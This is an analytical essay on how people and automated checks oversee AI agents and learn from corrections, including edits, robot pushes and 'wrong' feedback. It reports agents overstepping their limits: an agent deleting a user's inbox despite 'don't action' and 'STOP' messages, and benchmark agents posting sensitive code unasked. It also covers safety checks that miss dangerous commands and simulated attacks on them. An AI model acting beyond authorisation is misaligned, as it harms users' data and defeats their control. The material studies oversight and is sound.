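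The study also doesn't report how often either side blocked harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) does give a figure for an earlier version of auto mode, which blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff.

It reached that figure in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, stopped 8.5% of the ordinary actions. A slower stage then reasoned about each action the filter had stopped, and released most of them. But it also released some actions it should have blocked. Anthropic tested this on 52 real cases in which the agent, trying to help, had gone further than an employee wanted. The fast filter missed 6.6% of them, and the two stages together missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true combined miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

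The testers' results also show that an approval is weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About one in 1,120 of the approved commands would then be dangerous, barely lower than the original one in 1,000. Only about one in 220 of the denied commands would be dangerous. A trainer who used these approvals as labels would mark most dangerous commands as good.

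### Comparing real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

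Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Someone working on a live database may have stayed in Manual mode because a mistake would do serious damage. Those sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if manual approval worked just as well.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions Anthropic flagged in each mode, which it doesn't report. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 in manual mode and 3,000 in auto mode. At the published percentages, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto sessions would have involved serious harm. Serious harm may well be rarer in auto mode, but the published comparison can't establish that.

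Anthropic was measuring its own product, which it was about to make the default for most users. But it also commissioned outside tests, for which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied simulated attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to keep clicking "OK" won't make them safe. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation that it resists attacks.

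### When people expect trouble

People do much better in a game where they know that some commands are threats. Wauters (2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*) analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which people approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed one threat in three.

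This vigilance also led players to block safe commands. They denied 45% of requests to clear out old build files, a routine step. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Seven percent approved everything. Players missed threats less often as they worked through the first few commands, but more often towards the end of a game, possibly because of fatigue or time pressure.

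In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve or deny each action blocked 59.6% of these.

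| Reviewers | Share of actions that were threats or went too far | Share of those that people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Testers hired by Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Players in the game analysed by Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |
| People in the study by Yan who approved every action | 39% | 59.6% |

The people, tasks and actions all differed, so the table can't isolate the effect of expecting trouble. Still, Wauters's players stopped 88% of the obviously destructive commands. If Anthropic's testers recognised danger equally well, stopping 13.6% means they paid proper attention to only about 15% of their prompts. Like the testers, developers usually don't expect trouble, because dangerous commands are rare in real work.

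In a second group, Yan added an automated reviewer, which approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven actions that went too far, but users blocked only 53.9% of the seven and approved the rest.

Some of those approvals were probably sensible, because a user may be glad of a suggestion that goes beyond the request. Among the people who reviewed every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

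A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information, marking each "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Like the developers who tried EvalGen, most preferred to see the case before deciding. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that reached them. Overall, the group blocked only 40% of overreaching actions. Yan assigned some late recruits to this group without randomising, which weakens the comparison with other groups, but the large share of "ask" rules doesn't depend on that comparison.

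### How far an approval reaches

Even a careful "yes" does not specify how much the user has authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches" (unused parallel versions of a project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

This is difficult for automated reviewers too. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history, and approving one action doesn't approve every similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

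Under Anthropic's current rules, an approval given in conversation normally covers one action, and the user has to name whatever makes that action risky, such as the branch to overwrite. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) supports requiring this much detail. It tested the automated reviewers in Claude Code and two rival agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and restarting services, and found that the reviewers worked better when given an explicit statement of what the user had authorised.

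Limits that a user states in conversation can also disappear. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but the agent started deleting her email anyway.

Yue explained that the inbox was too large. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary left out her instruction. She wrote "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW" from her phone, but the deletions continued, and she had to run to her computer to end them. PC Gamer notes that OpenClaw apparently recognises a message containing only the word "stop", which she never sent.

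Yue called it a rookie mistake and said she had become overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Those successes were little evidence of how the agent would handle an inbox large enough to trigger compaction. She also had no real approval gate, only a text instruction to the model. Afterwards, the agent said it would save her request as a permanent rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

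Claude Code's check has a similar weakness. If a user says "don't push", meaning the agent shouldn't upload its changes, the check blocks uploads as long as that message remains in its context. Compaction can remove the message, so Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a rule that the software enforces.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing blocks their actions. They collected 44 real cases and built 286 tasks from them. Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing and which actions the user did not authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there. The agent finds the correct fix, but it also publishes sensitive code in a reply from the user's account.

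They ran the tasks with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate was almost the same among runs that completed the task, so a user who judged only the result would have missed most of the violations. More reasoning made no overall difference, and agents were not significantly more careful when the unauthorised action would cause direct harm.

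Zhang and colleagues say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. That overstates the rate in everyday use, because they built the tasks around situations in which agents had already overstepped. But their method could also miss violations, since it checked only for the actions specified for each task. The tasks were also short, so none tested the kind of long session in which Yue had trouble.

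Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may prevent violations, or agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see. The simulated user always knew the limits and refused any proposal that broke them, but Yan found that real users often do not.

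### Letting a program approve the actions

The best argument for an automated check is that many people have already stopped reviewing the agent's actions. A check that misses 11% or even 17% of dangerous actions is far better than a user who approves nearly everything or has turned off the prompts. It examines the hundredth command as closely as the first, and after a false alarm the agent usually just has to try again. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

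Anthropic said in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for users who read every prompt, and in August it still recommended human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. An attentive user also knows things that aren't available to the check, such as that a colleague is using the database this afternoon.

Some actions also go beyond the request without being dangerous. An agent that archives a few unimportant emails when the user only wanted suggestions does no lasting damage, so a check aimed at destructive actions may allow it. Tasks with no direct harm accounted for 37% of the violations that Zhang and colleagues recorded. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted folders but did more than they were asked to do.

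*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automated reviewer that users can barely influence. Claude Code gives users more control, because they can add rules that block an action or force a prompt.

A program can screen the hundred small commands while the user reviews the plan, which takes one decision and lets them say what is wrong. However, auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which saves the user more interruptions but discourages the behaviour that Zhang and colleagues associated with fewer violations.

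## Pushing a robot arm and editing a draft: corrections that show the change

Denying one of Claude Code's commands stops the command but doesn't show Claude Code what to do instead. Pushing a robot's arm into a better position, or rewriting a sentence in a draft, shows at least part of the better behaviour. Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*, count this as a main advantage of interactive teaching, because the learner doesn't have to find that behaviour by trial and error. The learner still has to work out why the person made the change.

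### From a push to a new plan

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a coffee mug to a table, so high that the mug would break if it slipped. The robot's owner pushes the arm down. Robots traditionally treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path as soon as the owner lets go, so the owner has to keep pushing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, built a robot that treats the push as evidence of what the person wants.

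The robot scores possible paths by features such as height above the table and distance from the person. It adds up each feature along each path, multiplies each total by a weight, and follows the path with the highest score. The weights, θ, are its estimate of the person's goal.

A push happens at one moment, so the robot first turns it into a whole path. It bends the planned path, ξ<sub>R</sub>, in the direction of the push, spreads the change smoothly along it, and assumes that the person wants the result, ξ<sub>H</sub>. Then it updates the weights:

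$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

Φ stands for a path's feature totals, and α sets the step size. If the person's path has less of some feature than the planned path, the weight on that feature falls. The rule comes from a choice model like the one Jeon and colleagues use, with a penalty for the person's effort.

Suppose the weight on height is 0.1 and the weight on distance from the person is 1. The person pushes the arm straight down, which lowers the path's total height from 10 to 6 and leaves the distance at 6. With α at 0.1, the weight on height changes by 0.1 × (6 − 10), from 0.1 to −0.3, and the weight on distance stays the same.

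| Path | Height | Distance from the person | Score before the push | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 10 | 6 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Where the push led | 6 | 6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Lower still | 3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The robot now selects the lowest path, which is lower than the person pushed it. It keeps the mug low for the rest of the trip, though it may go too low and need a push back up.

People's pushes are also imprecise. If the person had pulled the arm slightly towards themselves while pushing it down, reducing the distance from 6 to 5, the weight on distance would have fallen to 0.9. The robot would have learned to give less priority to keeping away from people. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) later revised the method to reduce this kind of unintended learning.

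Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original method on ten people with technical backgrounds. In each task, the robot carried a cup and made one mistake, either tilting the cup, lifting it too high or passing it over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that always returned to its plan. With the learning robot, people pushed less hard and for less time, and the robot's path came closer to the right one. On a seven-point scale, people rated how well the learning robot understood them at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other. But they didn't find it any more predictable, and one person said it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

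The researchers chose the goal of each task and showed participants the right path beforehand, so participants didn't have to work out what they wanted. The robot had only two features to consider, its speed and the one that needed correcting. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to work out which of many features a push was meant to correct.

### Pushes the robot cannot explain

The person may also care about something that isn't on the robot's list of features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, and the push happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot infers that she wants it lower. Tracking uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot is uncertain only about how to weight the features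 it has, and no weighting of them captures what she wants.

Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to get the effect the robot noticed. The robot works out the smallest push, *u\**, that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push, *u*:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\big)}$$

Here *k* is the number of directions in which a person can push. Suppose there are two, and the robot's model includes only height. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared strength of 25. Pushing 3 units straight down would have lowered the arm just as much, with a squared strength of 9. So β̂ is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. If the person had pushed 3 units down and only half a unit sideways, β̂ would have been 4.

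The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push was about something its model includes, and learns less from the push when that probability is low. If it cut the update in the mug example to a tenth, the weight on height would fall by 0.04 instead of 0.4.

To measure β̂ in practice, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people each correct the arm's height, its distance from them or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot's model included only some of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting. In a second study, also with 12 people, the cautious robot ended up closer to the right behaviour than the original one when the feature was missing from the model, and did equally well when it was included.

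People noticed that the cautious robot learned fewer wrong lessons, but they didn't rate it better at completing the task, which makes sense because it had only learned to ignore their corrections. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a person tries to keep a mug upright, but the robot represents only distance from the table. The original method makes the arm oscillate. The cautious method greatly reduces this, but the mug stays tilted unless the person holds it upright.

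The check can also fail in two ways. A clumsy person who wants the arm lower may push it mostly sideways, and the robot will learn little from a relevant correction. Someone who pushes the arm straight down to keep it clear of a lamp will look very efficient, and the robot will wrongly learn that they like it low.

### Writing down a guess about the user

A system that describes preferences in words doesn't need a fixed list of features. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, use this idea in CIPHER, a writing assistant. When a user edits a draft, CIPHER uses a language model to infer a preference that would explain the changes, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores it with a numerical summary of the source document. For the next task, it finds the most similar earlier documents, combines up to five of their stored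 preferences into one, and adds that to the instructions for the new draft. If the user then changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the preference it has just used. The underlying model never changes, and users can read and correct the stored preferences.

The score is the total edit distance, the number of tokens a user has to insert, delete or replace to turn each draft into the version they want. This measures the effort of a change, not its importance: removing the word "not" from an email takes about one token of editing, while turning a paragraph into bullet points may take dozens.

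Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also simulated the user, whose preferences depended on the document's source. The simulated user preferred Wikipedia pages as short bullet points and news articles as stories for young children. CIPHER had access to the documents but not the names of their sources.

| What the assistant used | Tokens edited, summaries | Tokens edited, emails |
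|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference inferred from all past edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits, shown as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| The true preference | 6,573 | 1,851 |

These are the best results for each method. CIPHER cut editing by about 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. In the second row, the assistant learned too broad a lesson. It applied one preference to every summary and caused more editing than an assistant that learned nothing, presumably because a style that suits a Wikipedia page can be wrong for a children's story.

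CIPHER's guesses were often wrong, even when they helped. In the version that needed the least email editing, the guess was closest to the correct source's preference only 36% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Another version got 49% right but needed more editing. The results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a low edit score is weak evidence that a system has understood the user. For example, a guess of "informal and short" may save a lot of editing even if the user really wants "no closing line".

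The simulated user also had a fixed preference and edited any draft that didn't meet it. Gao and colleagues did ask three people to edit 20 summaries, but told them which preference to apply. The people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference.

### Edits by people doing their jobs

*Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Airbnb that takes notes during customer support conversations. Staff correct the notes, and each edited note immediately goes into the model's instructions for the rest of that case. Airbnb has also trained the model on these edits, but it screens them first because some reflect one person's taste or the needs of one case. A language model and human reviewers check the edits, another model rewrites the poor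 ones, and only clear improvements go into the training data.

This training raised the overall score on 1,200 cases from 0.879 to 0.885. Nearly all of the gain came from more complete notes. The improvement is statistically significant but small, perhaps because an earlier round of training on other data had already raised the score from 0.787. An AI judge did the scoring, so the result doesn't measure how much editing the training saved the staff.

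Professional writers' edits have also proved useful for training models to judge writing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professionals had edited. The best one matched existing human judgements about which of two texts was better 74% of the time, while leading general-purpose models did little better than chance. Experienced writers agreed with its choices on new texts 66% of the time. The data didn't include the editors' reasons, so for some versions of the models the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet make up plausible ones, which may not be the ones the editors had in mind.

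The reason for an edit matters most when the editor knows something the model doesn't. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 medical notes that software had drafted from doctor-patient conversations. It estimates that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs could not support. If a doctor adds a recent lab result, for example, the addition is correct, but a model trained to reproduce it learns to write lab results it has never seen.

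This is much like the robot with the missing feature, and the remedy is similar. Jeong and colleagues tested it on hospital discharge summaries. No public collection of real edits existed, so they had GPT-5.5 edit AI drafts to match what clinicians had written. They trained three small models on the edited drafts, either as they stood or after undoing every change that the patient's earlier notes didn't support.

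Training on the raw edits made the summaries more like clinicians' work but less faithful to the records. For one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a measure of matching medical terms rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while its accuracy score fell from 3.4 to 1.9 out of 5. Models trained only on the supported edits generally kept much of the gain in resemblance, with little or no loss of accuracy. When nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions, they found the untrained model more faithful than the one trained on raw edits in eight cases. They found the model trained on supported edits at least as faithful as the untrained one in nine.

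Filtering can also remove the part of a correction that mattered. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) found full support for only 74.8% of the factual claims in customer support workers' replies. The researchers rewrote the replies without the unsupported claims and trained a model on them, but its answers matched the intended ones only 55.2% of the time, well below a GPT-5.5 baseline. The workers could see more of the customer's situation than the model could, and some of that information was essential to the answer. In such cases, it would be better to give the model the missing information than to remove it from the training replies.

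### Faults that survive the edit

Suppose a draft has five faults, and a tired user has a 60% chance of fixing each one. Only 8% of the edited drafts will be free of faults, and the average one will still have two. A model that copies the edited drafts will learn the remaining faults.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, compared copying with the more cautious lesson that the edit is merely an improvement, using simulated users who either fixed everything they disliked or fixed only some of it. They then measured how much editing a thorough user would still have to do, as a share of the draft's length. For summaries, the results were:

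| Training method | Edits from thorough users | Edits from users who fixed only some faults |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Copy the edited version | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited version to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Copying worked well with thorough users but hardly at all with users who fixed only some faults. Learning from the comparison helped a little with partial edits, but with thorough edits it did worse than no training. Combining the two was best for summaries, but for emails with partial edits it led to more editing than the comparison alone (0.49 against 0.34). A developer would need to know how thorough the users are before choosing a method, or try several and keep the one that leads to the least editing, as Misra and colleagues propose.

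Real users often leave an AI's draft unchanged. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues, then gave them AI versions to edit until the text reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of these versions, mostly lightly. Other people judged the writers' views to be 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme when they read the AI-assisted paragraphs than when they read the writers' own, an effect most of the writers had said they didn't want.

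The writers preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time, so laziness doesn't fully explain why they edited so little. Warning a new group about the distortions didn't make them edit more. They may have thought the clearer prose was worth some distortion, or they may not have seen the problem in their own paragraph. Either way, a system like CIPHER would treat the 77% of paragraphs left unedited as confirmation of its guess about the user.

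As AI drafts become better and more fluent, a falling edit distance may partly reflect people checking less. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, mainly because of qualities such as readability. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) studied people new to writing audio descriptions of videos. Better drafts more than halved the time these describers needed, but the describers could still miss subtle inaccuracies or stick too closely to the draft's wording.

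### One edit, several possible lessons

Even a complete and careful edit doesn't show where else it should apply. Bajcsy and colleagues left open the question of when a robot should apply a lesson to a new task. Someone who pushes a mug lower may want all mugs lower, or may be worried only about this one.

Experts find this hard to judge in text as well. Jeong and colleagues asked three nurse practitioners whether each of 25 edits reflected a general improvement or one clinician's preference. All three agreed on only 16 of them, and GPT-5.5 matched the majority on 13. Removing the edits GPT-5.5 labelled personal also reduced the improvement, so some of them were probably useful to everyone.

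After an edit, CIPHER applies what it learned to similar documents, which works when the subject determines the style. Suppose a user changes "Dear Ms Novak" to "Hi Jana" in an email about a late delivery. CIPHER may then greet the next client whose delivery is late just as casually, although the user writes that way only to Jana. If the user notices the greeting before sending the second email, editing it would help to correct the mistake.

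## An experiment comparing "wrong" with "what is wrong" and "how to fix it"

A user who doesn't want to edit a faulty answer can explain how to fix it, point out what is wrong, or just say "wrong". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend compared these three kinds of comment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, the study with the vegan pasta example. They gave language models answers that contained a known error and counted how often the models fixed it after each kind of comment.

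### One planted error per answer

The researchers took 500 difficult requests from real users, mostly about software, maths and logic, and assumed that the answers from OpenAI's o3 model were correct. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer, changing as little as possible.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | High inflation made the central bank raise interest rates → the bank's higher rates caused the inflation |
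| Essential detail missing | A database command that deletes inactive users → one that deletes all users |
| Name swapped | Instructions to use one programming library → instructions to use a similar but wrong one |
| Logic reversed | Install only if the user is an administrator → install only if the user is not |

Human reviewers checked 64 of the 2,000 faulty answers and judged 92% of them to be clearly wrong. The same method of altering answers worked badly on creative writing, where only 59% of the altered answers were clearly wrong, so the main results exclude creative writing.

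Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three comments on each faulty answer, in the style of a user typing in a hurry. For a reversed comparison in a piece of code, these could be "Nope", "Check your if statement" and "You put < instead of >". Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, and Qwen3-8B, a small one, then revised the answers after receiving one of these comments or none. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the error. It always compared the revision with the most detailed comment, even if the revising model had received only "Nope".

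| What the model was told | Errors fixed, large model | Errors fixed, small model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That the answer was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.85% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, a bare "no" brought about a third of the improvement that the full fix did:

$$\frac{89.7-86.3}{95.6-86.3}\approx 0.37 \qquad\qquad \frac{59.5-49.2}{80.8-49.2}\approx 0.33$$

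Describing the problem produced 70% of the full improvement for the large model but only 53% for the small one. Evidently, the small model often couldn't fix a problem even when given a description of it.

These fractions are rough. The two middle rows come from only 400 faulty answers per model, so chance could move the large model's 89.7% by about three points either way. That makes its 3.4-point gain from a bare "no" uncertain, though the small model's 10-point gain is reliable. The paper's main results, from all 2,000 answers, also differ for the small model, at 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With those figures, a bare "no" would account for nearly half of the small model's improvement.

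### Why a bare "no" helps at all

The model had instructions to revise its answer and look for gaps and inaccuracies even when it got no comment, so the benefit of "wrong" can't come just from getting a second attempt. The comment adds the information that there is an error to find. As with a rejected email draft, the model can then turn to its next most likely guess. For example, it can reverse a comparison that it had given some chance of being backwards but would otherwise have left alone.

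Models also often fail to check for errors that they could fix. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. When a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, the model corrected it. When the same claim appeared in its own answer, it stopped there. Across 14 open models, the models reached the right answer 64.5% less often on average when the mistake was in their own answer. Adding "Wait" after the mistake cut this gap by 89%. Tsui explains the gap by noting that the examples used to train these models rarely show anyone correcting themselves.

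Most of those mistakes were also planted. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made naturally as if they were a user's, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. Asking a model to look again may therefore help much less with real errors than with planted ones.

A bare "no" doesn't help a model that keeps giving the same answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on maths problems, allowing it one attempt at each. When they later told it to try again after each mistake, it gave the same wrong answer five times in a row on about 70% of the problems it never solved. The usual training rewards a model for settling on one answer and doesn't teach it what to do after a rejection.

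A bare "no" can also lead a model to change the wrong thing. It lowered the share of reversed causes that the large model fixed from 84.8% to 79.6%, while a description of the problem raised it to 91.1%. The drop may be due to chance, because there were only about 100 answers for each type of error. But a real effect is plausible, since a sentence with cause and effect reversed still reads smoothly, and a model looking for a mistake may change something that looks more suspicious.

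### Mistakes that models make themselves

The planted errors were easy to undo because the rest of the answer was still correct, but a model that has misunderstood a problem may have to start again. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback on models' own wrong answers. After each wrong answer, the model was either told "The answer is wrong!" or given an explanation of what had gone wrong, written by GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often a full solution. The model could use up to ten rounds of feedback.

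Explanations helped much more than a bare "no". On AIME 2024, a maths competition, three Llama models finished 27 to 33 percentage points higher with explanations. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the difference was 7 to 13 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 27-point difference is eight problems. The explanations may also have given away part of the solution, because the researchers removed only the final answer from them.

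Jiang and colleagues found that on two other multiple-choice tests, models often stuck to one or two options even after repeatedly being told only that these were wrong, although they could have crossed off each rejected option. Even good explanations didn't always help. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had the wrong answer after ten rounds, an automated review usually attributed this to the model not using clear feedback, and much less often to the feedback itself.

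Language models have long been worse at finding errors than at fixing them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) showed that models were bad at locating mistakes in a chain of reasoning but could correct them once they knew the location. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that later models still struggled to locate the mistake in a student's solution, even with a correct solution for comparison. Models have improved since then, and Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the planted errors without any comment. A description of the error helps most when a model can't find the error by itself, which happens less often with better models.

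Students also learn more from detailed feedback. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined the results of 435 studies. Rewards and punishments improved results by 0.24 standard deviations on average. Feedback that typically gave the right answer improved them by 0.46, and feedback that also helped students understand and monitor how they worked improved them by 0.99. The studies differed in many other ways, and measured what students learned, not whether they could repair one piece of work.

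### Are real users' comments any use?

The comments in the main experiment came from a model that knew exactly what the error was. Real users may be vague or mistaken, or may ask for several things at once. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) points out that one message can combine a necessary correction, an optional preference and an unrelated request.

Real users also usually say more than "wrong". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found 101 pieces of feedback in a sample of conversations with chatbots. The user repeated or rephrased the request in 37, asked for clarification in 24, and said what the answer should have been in 18. Only 13 just said that the answer was wrong, and the other nine were positive. The paper argued that developers were overlooking a large supply of free,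 useful feedback.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were more sceptical. They collected conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. They then had GPT-4o mini write two new answers, one based on the original answer and the complaint, and the other based only on the original request. A reward model scored both. If the complaint contained useful information, the answer that used it should usually have scored higher.

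| Source of the conversations | Wins for the answer that used the complaint, if the scorer saw the complaint | Wins if the scorer did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, from a site where people compare chatbots | 48% | 19% |
| WildChat, from a free chatbot | 44% | 9% |

Even when the scorer saw the complaint, the answer that used it won slightly less than half the time. Liu, Zhang and Choi concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal. They also noticed that some users praised chatbots for going along with harmful requests.

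### Judges that miss the correction

The 2026 study argues that the comments were useful but the AI judges failed to recognise the better answers. It repeated the comparison on 1,000 comments from real conversations. The large model did what the user's comment asked in 89% of its revisions when it saw the comment, and in 70% when it didn't. For the small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet when Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions, it more often chose the one written without the comment.

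The judge sometimes had good reason to choose the revision written without the comment, because both revisions might solve the problem and that one might be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the revision that used the comment had solved the problem and the other had not. In those cases, the judge should always have chosen the successful revision.

| Revisions by | Planted errors: judge was right | Real conversations: judge was right |
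|---|---|---|
| Large model | 54.6% of 205 | 34% of 215 |
| Small model | 80.9% of 574 | 54% of 274 |

When an original answer and its faulty version differed only in the planted errors, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. But revisions also change the wording and layout. Models that had not seen a comment made more changes to style, and the researchers think the judge favoured those models' revisions because of this polish.

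The judge also did not see the user's comment, so it had to find the error itself. The researchers suspected that models miss the same errors when they judge as when they revise. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. It was right 88% of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without help, and 72% on questions where it had needed the comment. This fits their explanation, though the second set of questions may simply have been harder to judge.

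Showing the judge the right answer may not be enough. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often failed to grade by a supplied answer when it conflicted with their training. Those answers were deliberately false, which makes the failure easier to understand. But a user's correction will sometimes conflict with a model's training too, and the user may be right.

### How far the reply succeeds

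The low figures for real conversations depend on knowing which revision solved the problem, and an automatic grader decided that. The researchers compared the grader's verdicts with a person's using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is how often the two agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. If chance alone would produce 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.24 means they agreed about 70% of the time. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes in real conversations may therefore have been the grader's. The 54.6% for planted errors is less dramatic, but it is much better supported because kappa was higher there.

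For real conversations, "solved" also meant that the revision did what the comment asked. A model that has read the comment has an advantage at this, even if the comment is wrong or unhelpful. The researchers tried to remove comments that reflected only one person's taste or situation, which eliminated about half of them. Liu, Zhang and Choi did not filter their complaints this way, so their set was noisier.

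The reply explains some of the result. The share of wins fell from 48% to 19% when the scorer wasn't given the complaint, as one would expect from a scorer that misses corrections. But the reply doesn't fully explain why answers that used the complaint won less than half the time even when the scorer was given it. The scorer may also have scored polished answers higher, or the new answers may have fixed the user's complaint but become worse in other ways.

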